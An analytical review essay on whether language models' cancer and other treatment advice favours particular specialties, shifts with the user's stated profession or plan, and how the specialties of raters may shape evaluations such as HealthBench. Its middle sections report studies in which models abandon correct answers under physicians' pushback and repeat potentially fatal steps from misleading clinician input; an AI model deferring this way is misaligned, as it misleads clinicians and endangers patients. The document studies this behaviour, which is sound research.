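In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured how aggressive four models' treatment recommendations are when the prompt states no preference. The two cases came from notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model recommended a plan and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

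Basu then added one sentence about what the patient wanted, such as the safest option or the longest possible life, and recorded how much the rating changed. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

| Model | Default rating, cancer case | Default rating, heart case | Average shift in points | Shifts in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
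| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 rated its plan for the heart patient higher than its plan for the cancer patient. This is weak evidence that it favours intensive treatment in cardiology, because each default rating comes from a single answer about a single patient. The patients themselves may explain the difference, since chest discomfort can be an emergency. The models also rated their own plans, and GPT-5.2 may give the same plan a higher rating than Claude would. Basu acknowledges that no clinicians checked the ratings and describes the study as a pilot.

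Even reliable ratings would not reveal specialty bias here, because neither case offered a choice between treatments from rival specialties. A model could also rate surgery and radiation as equally aggressive while always recommending surgery.

The results on patients' preferences are more informative. Every model acknowledged the stated preference every time, yet the ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on average. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift, but by the study's own index it is 13% to 27%. The index also understates the shifts because it divides them by four points, and only a model starting at 1 or 5 could move that far. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3, so it could move by at most two points, and its average shift of 1.1 points was more than half of that. It is also unclear how far a rating should move, since a patient who says that cost doesn't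 matter may need the same treatment as before.

Basu tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. With the original prompt, the rating had moved in the predicted direction for four of the eight preferences. This rose to five when the model had to score each treatment against several criteria, and also when it had to state its own default orientation first. Giving the model examples of how preferences should change advice made the shifts larger but did not improve their direction. Asking what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values had the same effect. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering made the shifts slightly smaller.

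For the sixth change, Basu sent the recommendation to a second prompt that acted as an ethics auditor. This could not have made a difference, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but did not use them to revise the recommendation. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect, and an improvement from four to five depends on one preference in one case. The companies behind all four models have since released newer ones.

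### More treatment than doctors, or less?

Studies that compare models with doctors disagree about whether models recommend too much treatment. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) covered three decisions: whether patients could look after themselves at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed medical resources. Most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than physicians did, which is a lean towards more care in general. The models included Qwen2.5-32B, which is no longer recent.

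GPT-4o, also an older model, leaned the opposite way in Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues' *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*. The study covered 844 Italian patients who had had surgery for a common, hormone-sensitive type of early breast cancer. All would take hormone-blocking drugs, and the question was whether to add chemotherapy. Their doctors had ordered a genomic test, which uses the activity of the tumour's genes to estimate the risk of the cancer returning. The doctors and GPT-4o each made a recommendation before and after seeing the result.

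| Share recommended chemotherapy | Doctors, before the test | GPT-4o, before | Doctors, after | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 607 patients of one university hospital | 58% | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| 237 patients in a study at several hospitals | 54% | 43% | 28% | 25% |

GPT-4o's first answers were closer to the final rates of chemotherapy, but it had not necessarily picked the right patients. In the smaller group, it changed its recommendation for 40% of patients after the test, while the doctors changed theirs for 37%. It was also much better at recognising low-risk tumours than high-risk ones. Among women past the menopause in the larger group, it correctly identified 87% of the low-risk tumours and 43% of the high-risk ones. It may therefore have recommended chemotherapy less often partly because it underestimated high-risk tumours.

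This comparison cannot show specialty bias, because medical oncologists usually give both chemotherapy and hormone-blocking drugs. But it is evidence against models always favouring more treatment. The gap almost disappeared once both sides had the test result, so the lean mattered mainly while the evidence was uncertain. Choices between surgery and radiation often stay uncertain because no test result settles them.

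Radiotherapy studies have found models recommending too much as well as too little. Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, gave GPT-4 the details of 101 patients with brain or spinal tumours and asked whether it would perform radiotherapy. GPT-4 disagreed with a tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several fields, about 24 of the patients, and in 18 of those cases it recommended radiotherapy when the board had not. But in the 61 cases with clear guidelines, GPT-4 departed from the guidelines 14 times, each time by leaving out recommended radiotherapy.

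So GPT-4 overtreated by the board's standard but undertreated by the guidelines'. The board had often omitted radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended, and the model seems to have fallen between the two. Anyone who reports that a model "overtreats" therefore has to specify the standard they are comparing it with.

Tini and colleagues also asked a radiation oncologist outside the board for a separate opinion on each patient. GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy more often than this specialist did. If the model had simply picked up radiation oncologists' preference for radiotherapy, we would not expect it to recommend the treatment more often than one of them. But the question mentioned only radiotherapy, which may have encouraged GPT-4 to say yes. The main alternative was observation, so we can't tell whether the model favoured radiotherapy or treatment in general. Only one of its 101 answers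 changed when the researchers asked again 30 days later.

Some recommendations for unnecessary treatment are simply errors, which newer models may not repeat. Researchers gave several models from 2023 and 2024 the case of an 80-year-old woman who had had a breast removed and had no cancer in her lymph nodes. Trials and guidelines supported leaving out radiotherapy. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a fully correct answer when asked the plain question four or five times each. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, were right every time.

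GPT-4o's answers about this woman leaned towards leaving out radiotherapy but still wrongly treated it as an option. GPT-4o also recommended chemotherapy less often than doctors did, but together these findings are only weak evidence that it favours radiation over drugs. The two studies involved different patients, and only one woman's case in the second tested whether GPT-4o could leave out radiotherapy.

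### Choices between specialties

Liver cancer is a better place to look for specialty bias, because surgeons can remove a tumour, other specialists can destroy it or block its blood supply, and oncologists can give drugs that act throughout the body. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' recommendations with the treatment that 13,614 Korean patients had received. GPT-4o's recommendation matched the patient's treatment in 31% of cases, Gemini 2.0's in 33% and Claude 3.5's in 27%.

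Much of the disagreement concerned patients with advanced cancer. When their livers still worked well, doctors often preferred to treat the tumour within the liver, although guidelines recommended drugs. Specialty preference could explain this pattern, but so could good judgement about patients who were fit enough for more than drugs. The registry did not include scans or tumours' locations within the liver, so the doctors had information that the models lacked.

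Yang and colleagues supplied the guidelines and told the models to follow them, so the results indicate how doctors departed from guidelines but little about what the models would have recommended by default. The survival data also don't establish whether the doctors or the models were right. Among patients with early cancer, those whose treatment matched GPT-4o's recommendation died at a 26% lower rate than the others, after adjustment. Among patients with advanced cancer, those whose treatment matched died at a 65% higher rate. Doctors may have reserved local treatment for the healthier patients, who would have lived longer anyway.

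All three models are now old, and a result for one model may not apply to another. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* found that models differed markedly in how often they agreed with a liver tumour board.

More recently, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department in *Consistent but Biased*, using 20 published cases in which worn discs and bones in the neck were pressing on the spinal cord. For mild cases, guidelines accept either surgery or supervised rehabilitation. Seven copies of language models played the staff, including a rehabilitation physician who argued for treatment without surgery. DeepSeek's v4-pro, playing the head of department, then made the decision.

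With no instructions about leadership style, the head chose to operate at once in 57% of 60 rulings and to order more tests first in 42%. The researchers counted all 60 as intending surgery, including one for care without surgery, which must have qualified because the head had judged surgery to be indicated. In reality, 19 of the 20 patients had an operation, two of them after a delay. A model that always planned surgery would therefore have nearly matched what the doctors did, so these cases leave little room to detect a bias toward surgery.

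The best hint of a default preference for surgery comes from six cases that Bai and colleagues classed as borderline or that had ended without an operation. The model intended surgery every time in these cases too. But the prompt had put it in charge of a surgical department, and the researchers, who were not clinicians, sorted the cases themselves. A much better test of the default would use the same cases without that role and include more patients who could reasonably avoid surgery.

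### The same answer every time

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the method a direct test needs, although its cases do not involve rival specialties. It uses 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding psychiatric patients against their will or letting them leave. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. The researchers randomised the order of the options and put each case to 12 models ten times. Twenty-five American physicians each answered every case once.

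The physicians were often divided, with neither option supported by more than 70% of them in 24 of the 50 cases. By contrast, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose one option, about 99% of answers still recommended one, so the instruction did not cause the consistency. The consistency also depended little on wording. Paraphrasing the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of the decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question and 23% when they reversed the values.

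The models' explanations were more balanced than their decisions. The models usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option, though they gave more space to the values that supported their choice. A man with prostate cancer could likewise read a fair account of surgery and radiation and still get the same recommendation every time he asked. Counting how often an answer mentions each treatment would not detect that consistent preference.

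This doesn't show that models are more rigid than doctors, because each physician answered each case only once, so nobody knows how often the same physician would have changed their mind. The physicians disagreed with one another, so it is fairer to compare them with different models. The 12 models' priorities varied about as much as the 25 physicians' did, with no significant difference. But a patient who asks one chatbot several times may hear only one view, where several doctors would probably give more than one.

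To estimate those priorities, Chandak and colleagues scored how each option affected four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. An option scored +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. For each value, they subtracted the second option's score from the first's to get a difference, *D*. They then found the weights, *w*, that best fitted each model's or physician's choices in this equation:

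log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + *w*₃*D*₃ + *w*₄*D*₄

A decision-maker with a large weight for autonomy tends to choose the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when that option does somewhat worse on the other values. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy had a share of 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of the individual physicians.

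The exact shares are less certain than they look, because when other physicians rescored the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same most important value. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable, and GPT-5.2 remained among the furthest. Several of these models now have newer versions, whose priorities may differ.

Researchers could measure specialty bias by adding a term, *sT*, to a similar equation, where *T* is +1 if the first option is surgery and −1 if it is radiation. If *s* were clearly above zero, the model would favour surgery by more than the patient's values could explain. Chandak and colleagues cannot estimate *s* from their own cases, because they left out dilemmas that depended on which treatment works better and did not separate the physicians by specialty. They also told the models to answer as an experienced physician.

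In the spine surgery simulation, the simulated head of department gave the same ruling in all three runs for only half the cases. This appears to contradict the finding that models are consistent, but most of the variation was between operating at once and ordering tests first, and the plan to operate hardly changed. Whether a model appears consistent can therefore depend on which options the researchers offer. In a test of specialty bias, the options should differ in who provides the treatment, not in when it begins.

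Models can also reproduce doctors' overall priorities closely. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models and physicians ranked preventive services when there wasn't time for all of them, and found an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models that reasoned before answering agreed more closely with the physicians, even though some models achieved more years of life per service by being more selective. If the same holds for cancer treatment, better reasoning might bring a model closer to specialists' habits without making its advice more neutral. But the study compared models with physicians in general, so it cannot show which specialty's habits a model would follow.

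## Does the advice change with the profession of the person asking?

Language models accept false medical claims more often from users who say they are doctors, and they shift their advice towards a plan a clinician has already written down. Most of the evidence comes from questions with a right answer. Nobody in these studies asked a model about the same patient once as a urologist and once as a radiation oncologist, so we don't know whether the model would recommend each specialist's own treatment.

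A prompt can give the model a role ("You are a urologist"), state the user's profession ("I'm a urologist"), or state the user's plan ("I'm going to recommend surgery"). Real messages often mix the three. A urologist who types "I'm planning to operate on this man, do you agree?" states a plan and implies a profession. Researchers have to vary the three separately, because a model's advice could shift toward the user's plan even if the user's profession has no effect.

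### Giving the model a role

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, described a 14-year-old boy who was short for no known medical reason. His growth hormone level was below the usual American threshold but above the one many other countries use, so doctors could reasonably disagree about treating him. GPT-4 wrote a letter arguing for growth hormone when given the role of a children's hormone specialist, and a letter refusing to pay for it when given the role of an insurance company's representative. Both letters cited the fact that the boy's bones were slightly ahead of his age, the specialist's as a reason to hurry and the insurer's as a sign of normal growth.

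Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) described this as a change in the model's clinical judgement. That overstates the result, because the researchers had asked the model, as the "specialist", to write a letter seeking approval, and any model that followed the instruction would have argued for treatment. The refusal is more informative, since the model, as the "insurer", was only asked to reply to the doctor. But the researchers tested only one case on one model, which is now long out of date.

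Roles can also change decisions that have a reference answer. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on the cases of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, along with 201 routine cases. For each patient, the model chose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care. One added sentence giving the model the role of an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases, but often lowered it on the routine cases, by about 10 points.

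Medical roles made the models choose urgent care more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model, but may not have made them more skilled. Choosing urgent care more often would raise accuracy in a group where most patients need it and lower accuracy in a group where most don't. This resembles specialty bias, but it favours urgent care rather than one specialty's treatment. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test specialist roles such as surgeon or radiation oncologist.

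In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) took 100 digestive cancer cases from a German hospital's tumour board and had GPT-5 answer each one as a surgical oncologist, a medical oncologist and a radiation oncologist. The wording changed with the role, with terms typical of the specialty in at least 94% of answers for every role, but the advice changed much less. All three roles recommended the same category of treatment for 72 of the 100 patients. The surgical and medical roles each agreed with the real board on 84 patients and the radiation role on 78, a difference that could be due to chance.

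The roles disagreed more about some cancers than others. Stifini and colleagues reported how divided the three answers were for each cancer type. Their figures imply disagreement on 10 of the 20 patients with liver or bile duct cancer, but on only 2 of 20 with pancreatic cancer and 2 of 20 with oesophageal cancer. The board had recommended surgery and drugs equally often for liver and bile duct cancer, so the role may matter more when the choice is more open.

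Even so, the 28 disagreements may not come from the roles. GPT-5 answered each case only once in each role, and three answers in the same role might also have differed. The disagreements also don't mean that GPT-5's answers favoured each role's own treatment. In the surgical role, 61% of answers included a treatment decision that belonged to another specialty, which does not suggest a narrow preference for operating.

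The study could also have missed a preference for radiation, because none of its nine treatment categories was for radiotherapy alone. If GPT-5 in the radiation role had added radiotherapy to a plan that already combined surgery and drugs, the plan would have stayed in the same category. So the result is good evidence that a role changes GPT-5's vocabulary more than its broad choice of treatment, but weaker evidence that specialty roles have no effect. Newer models may also behave differently.

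### Telling the model the user's profession

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, changed the user's stated job while keeping the question the same. They took 500 questions with verified answers from American government health websites and paired each with a plausible false claim. The user made the claim as a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. In half of the conditions, the claim came in the first message. In the others, the model answered first, and the user challenged it only if the answer was correct. The study ran 1.2 million trials across five models with downloadable weights.

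| User's stated role | Model accepted a false claim in the first message | Model gave up a correct answer when challenged | Odds of giving it up, compared with a layperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1 |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% | 2.62 |

The odds that a language model gave up its correct answer (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) were 2.62 times as high when a physician challenged it as when a layperson did, although the raw rate was only about 1.8 times as high. The odds figure is larger because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between language models, and some questions produced far more false agreement than others. The models still kept their correct answer about 91% of the time when a physician challenged them.

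A user's influence on the models doesn't closely follow expertise. Medical students had almost as much influence as physicians and much more than nurses, and two of the five models abandoned correct answers more often for medical students than for physicians. The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B abandoned 20.8% of its correct answers for physicians and 9.8% for laypeople, while GPT-OSS-120B abandoned no more than 0.5% for anyone. Ping and colleagues did not test the closed models that most people use.

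The study leaves out two comparisons that are important for specialty bias. It didn't specify the physicians' specialties, so we can't compare the answers a urologist and a radiation oncologist would get. Every user also made a false claim, so the results don't show whether mentioning a job, such as urologist, would change the answer to a neutral question, which contains no claim to agree with.

### Showing the model the user's plan

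Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when a model sees a clinician's reasoning before giving its own. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 variants, which differed partly in how much they reasoned before answering. Each variant listed possible diagnoses and next steps, such as tests and referrals, both from the case alone and after seeing a clinician's list of the same. The researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They ran every version 20 times.

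At least three of the model's next steps matched the clinician's in 20.3% of runs without the clinician's list and 53.8% with it. A good model and a good doctor will choose some of the same tests anyway, so the effect of seeing the list is the increase of 33.5 percentage points.

The expert lists always contained the correct diagnosis. Seeing one made the models include that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. But a model could improve just by copying the list, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning.

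For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often than they had on their own. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, the oldest, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The average loss was much smaller than the average gain from the expert list, but the comparison isn't fair because the expert list contained the correct diagnosis and the misleading list only omitted it.

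The next steps are closer to a choice of treatment, and the models copied bad advice as well as good. Other clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could do. Of the steps they rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length, repeated 11%.

More reasoning reduced the effect, though not in every model. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points to misleading input without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs also helped. Across all variants, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert lists.

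The simplest remedy was to add a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure. In the three models tested, this recovered the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. It worked less reliably against the most dangerous steps, which GPT-5 kept repeating.

These remedies would probably work less well against specialty bias. Keeping the majority answer removes advice that a model gives only occasionally. If a model recommended surgery to a urologist in 19 runs out of 20, surgery would still be the majority answer, and Chandak and colleagues found that models usually repeat the same recommendation. Admitting doubt requires someone to add the sentence, which a specialist who firmly believes in their own treatment has little reason to do. A hospital could add it automatically, though.

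Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models about the final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had been wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when it had been right.

| Model | Changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one | Changed a correct diagnosis to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
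| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder both to mislead and to correct, so a model that resists a specialist is not necessarily a better adviser. Giving reasons did not always make the clinician more persuasive. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician explained the alternative, and 74% when the clinician merely asserted it. Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may have treated a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement. If so, a surgeon who simply recommends an operation could sway such a model more than one who carefully explains why.

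### Choices without a right answer

Each question in Ping and colleagues' study had a correct answer, so they could count how often a model abandoned it. But a man with localized prostate cancer may have no single correct treatment, so a model that switches from radiation to surgery when a urologist asks has not made a factual error. Only a few studies have changed the prompt in cases like this, and none varied the user's specialty.

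Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses on Initial Choice*, asked GPT-4 to choose a first diabetes drug in cases with no clear-cut answer. It chose metformin, a common first drug, in 12% of its answers, compared with 31% among endocrinologists. Rewording the prompt to encourage metformin raised GPT-4's figure to 25%. A prompt can change the model's choice on a question where doctors disagree. But this prompt openly favoured a drug, which a user's job title does not do, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

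The most relevant evidence concerns brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging places in an artery. A surgeon can open the skull and clip the aneurysm, or a doctor can fill it with fine metal coils through a catheter. Different specialists often perform the two procedures, though some neurosurgeons do both. If the aneurysm has not burst, doctors can also leave it alone and watch it.

In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave three models 67 real cases. They described each case first as a clinician would and then in the patient's voice, with the same facts and no stated preference. The table shows each model's most common answer over five runs and the decisions of the hospital's specialist team.

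| Adviser and wording | Watch | Coil | Clip | No clear recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4, clinician's description | 38 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.4, patient's voice | 38 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, clinician's description | 35 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, patient's voice | 42 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, clinician's description | 44 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, patient's voice | 39 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
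| Hospital's specialists | 49 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

When the message seemed to come from the patient, ChatGPT switched its recommendation from clipping to coiling for seven patients, and Gemini did so for six. Neither switched from coiling to clipping for any patient. Claude's shift was in the same direction but too small to test. Nobody had asked to avoid open surgery, which clipping requires, so the models may have inferred that a patient would want to. If a model can infer a patient's preference from the way a message is written, it could plausibly infer a surgeon's too.

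That last step is speculative, because Narayan and colleagues compared a clinical description with a patient's account and never stated the user's profession. Each model also kept between 78% and 97% of its definite recommendations across all the changes of wording, including versions in which the patient was anxious.

Models may also defer more when the user's view is plausible. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models with patients who believed in a wrong diagnosis. When that diagnosis closely resembled the correct one, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient believed in an invented illness, the figures for those two models fell to 0% and 2.8%. A urologist's preference for surgery is more plausible than any of these wrong diagnoses, since the ProtecT trial supports surgery as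 much as radiation. Models might therefore defer more when the choice is between specialties' treatments, but this study tested patients' beliefs about diagnoses.

Such deference would be hard to detect. Suppose a urologist asks a model about 100 men for whom both treatments are reasonable, and the model recommends surgery for 80 of them. When a radiation oncologist asks about the same men, it recommends surgery for 30. Checking the answers against guidelines would reveal no mistakes in either set. Across both sets, surgery would get 55% of the recommendations, which looks almost neutral. Researchers would see the 50-point gap only if they asked about the same men twice, once as a urologist and once as a radiation oncologist, and compared the answers.

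The doctors would be even less likely to notice, because each sees only their own conversation. Lopez and colleagues point out that clinicians can at least see when a model openly agrees with them. When a model presents a clinician's ideas as part of its own analysis, the clinician may mistake them for an independent second opinion.

### When a model should defer to a specialist

Some changes in advice are reasonable. A urologist may have examined the man, seen his scans and heard what he wants, and the model has none of this information. If the urologist mentions that the man has an inflamed bowel, which radiation could make worse, that is a good reason for the advice to shift towards surgery. It should shift just as far if a radiation oncologist reports the same thing.

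The right response also depends on the request. If a patient and his urologist have already chosen surgery and the urologist asks for a letter to the patient's insurer, the model can properly argue for surgery, as GPT-4 argued for growth hormone. But an answer that depends on the urologist's job is much less useful when the urologist is asking which treatment would suit the patient better.

When a specialist recommends a treatment without giving reasons, a model should give the recommendation more weight if it is for a treatment other than the specialist's own. Suppose surgery would suit half of a group of men better and radiation the other half. A urologist who knows the men well but leans towards surgery recommends it to 90% of the first half and 70% of the second. A recommendation of surgery raises the probability that surgery suits a man better only from 50% to 56% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)),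 because the urologist would probably have recommended it anyway. A recommendation of radiation raises the probability that radiation suits him better from 50% to 75% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1)).

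## Does it matter which specialists rate the answers?

Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't, so a panel's ratings can depend on who sits on it. This evidence comes from appropriateness panels, groups of clinicians who rate, case by case, whether a procedure's expected benefit exceeds its harm. Developers of medical AI also rely on doctors' ratings, but none seems to have published those ratings broken down by specialty, so we don't know whether doctors show the same preference when they rate a chatbot's answers.

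### How an appropriateness panel works

The research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the best-known method in the 1980s. Trials often don't cover the full range of patients doctors see, so the method combines the available evidence with the judgement of a panel, usually of nine doctors. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works.

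Researchers first review the evidence and list "indications", which are short descriptions of types of patient. One might describe a patient with two narrowed arteries, a weakened heart, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. The lists have ranged from about 200 indications for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

Each panellist then rates the procedure for each indication from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that they are about equal or that the panellist can't judge. Panellists ignore cost and imagine an average patient who sees an average doctor in an average hospital, so their own success with a procedure isn't a reason to rate it highly.

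Panellists rate the whole list twice, first at home without contact with one another. Then they meet for a day or two, see how the group's ratings were spread, discuss the differences and rate every indication again individually. The moderator does not press them to agree. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding.

The verdict depends on the median, the middle rating when all nine are put in order. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that indication, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. But if the panel disagrees, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. By the usual rule, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

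An invented example shows how much a rating panel's membership can matter. Suppose every doctor who performs a procedure rates it 8 for one type of patient. The table shows the panel's verdict when the other doctors all rate it 5 and when they all rate it 2.

| Panel of nine | Others rate it 5 | Others rate it 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 who perform it, 7 others | Uncertain | Inappropriate |
| 3 who perform it, 6 others | Uncertain | Uncertain (disagreement) |
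| 5 who perform it, 4 others | Appropriate | Uncertain (disagreement) |
| 7 who perform it, 2 others | Appropriate | Appropriate |

The disagreement rule works well when opinions are sharply opposed and each side has at least three members, but it doesn't address milder differences. Replacing two doctors who don't perform the procedure with two who do can be enough to change the verdict from "uncertain" to "appropriate".

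### Panels with different members

RAND convened two nine-member panels in 1990 and 1991 to rate spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had only chiropractors, who use manipulation in their work, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. The chiropractors' panel rated 1,570 indications (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*, 1992).

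In *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, Coulter (1995) compared the two sets of ratings and found that the chiropractors' panel was more likely to rate an indication as appropriate. But both panels rated more indications as inappropriate than as appropriate, so the chiropractors did not approve everything they could treat.

Two panels of different people would differ somewhat even if their specialties were the same. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study that selected three panels at random for each of two topics. The panels agreed less about hysterectomy than about procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, for which the evidence was much stronger. So part of the gap between the two back pain panels could come from the individual members.

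Comparing members of the same panel partly avoids this problem, because they rate the same list after the same discussion. A European panel rated spinal cord stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the spinal cord to relieve chronic pain. *Appropriate referral and selection of patients with chronic pain* reports the median ratings separately for anaesthesiologists, neurosurgeons and other specialists, such as psychologists and physiotherapists. The three groups' medians led to the same verdict in 47% of the scenarios. Some of the differences in the other 53% may be as small as a 6 against a 7, and the panel as a whole was undecided about 61% of the scenarios.

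Doctors' ratings may depend on the procedures they perform and their hospitals offer, as well as on their specialty. A survey asked doctors to rate coronary angiography, which uses a catheter to take pictures of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. Cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated it higher than cardiologists who did not. Doctors whose hospitals offered angioplasty and bypass surgery also rated it higher for uncomplicated cases. Similarly, in the New York study of stents, cardiologists recommended the procedure more often if their hospital provided it. Even so, the surveyed doctors agreed with an expert panel about most indications for angiography.

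Fitch and colleagues report that earlier research found the same general tendency for doctors who perform a procedure to rate it higher, and for panels made up only of such doctors to find more indications appropriate. These comparisons don't show who is right. Surgeons may overrate an operation, or other doctors may underrate it because they seldom see patients who did well. Finding out would require comparing the ratings with patients' outcomes, but panels are most useful where good outcome data are missing.

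### Who rates medical AI

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, scores models' replies to 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Their specialties fall into 26 categories. The doctors wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), another test of medical AI. Each criterion adds points for something a reply should contain or subtracts them for something it should avoid.

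A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared its decisions with doctors' on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's agreement with the doctors was 0.707, slightly higher than the doctors' agreement with one another (0.681), so it is a reasonable substitute for a typical doctor in the group. But a grader that closely matches the doctors could also reproduce any preference that most of them share.

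*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the doctors. Usually two doctors had judged the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Which doctor was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was explained by neither.

The 2.4% measures only how lenient each doctor is overall, so it doesn't show that the choice of raters hardly matters. Suppose a urologist passes every reply that favours surgery and fails every reply that favours radiation, while a radiation oncologist does the opposite. If half the replies favour each treatment, both doctors would pass half of them and look equally lenient, and their biases would be part of the unexplained 81.8%.

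Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether doctors disagreed more or less often when judging cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. They acknowledge that the test was weak. The published data identify the doctors only by anonymous codes, so the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged, which a language model had sorted by specialty. Even with accurate records, this test could miss specialty bias, because two urologists who both prefer surgery would agree with each other.

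Another of their results seems to count against specialty bias. Doctors disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Disagreement was higher, at 28.0%, only where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information. If specialists disagree most when the evidence favours neither option, we might expect more disagreement in the medically uncertain cases.

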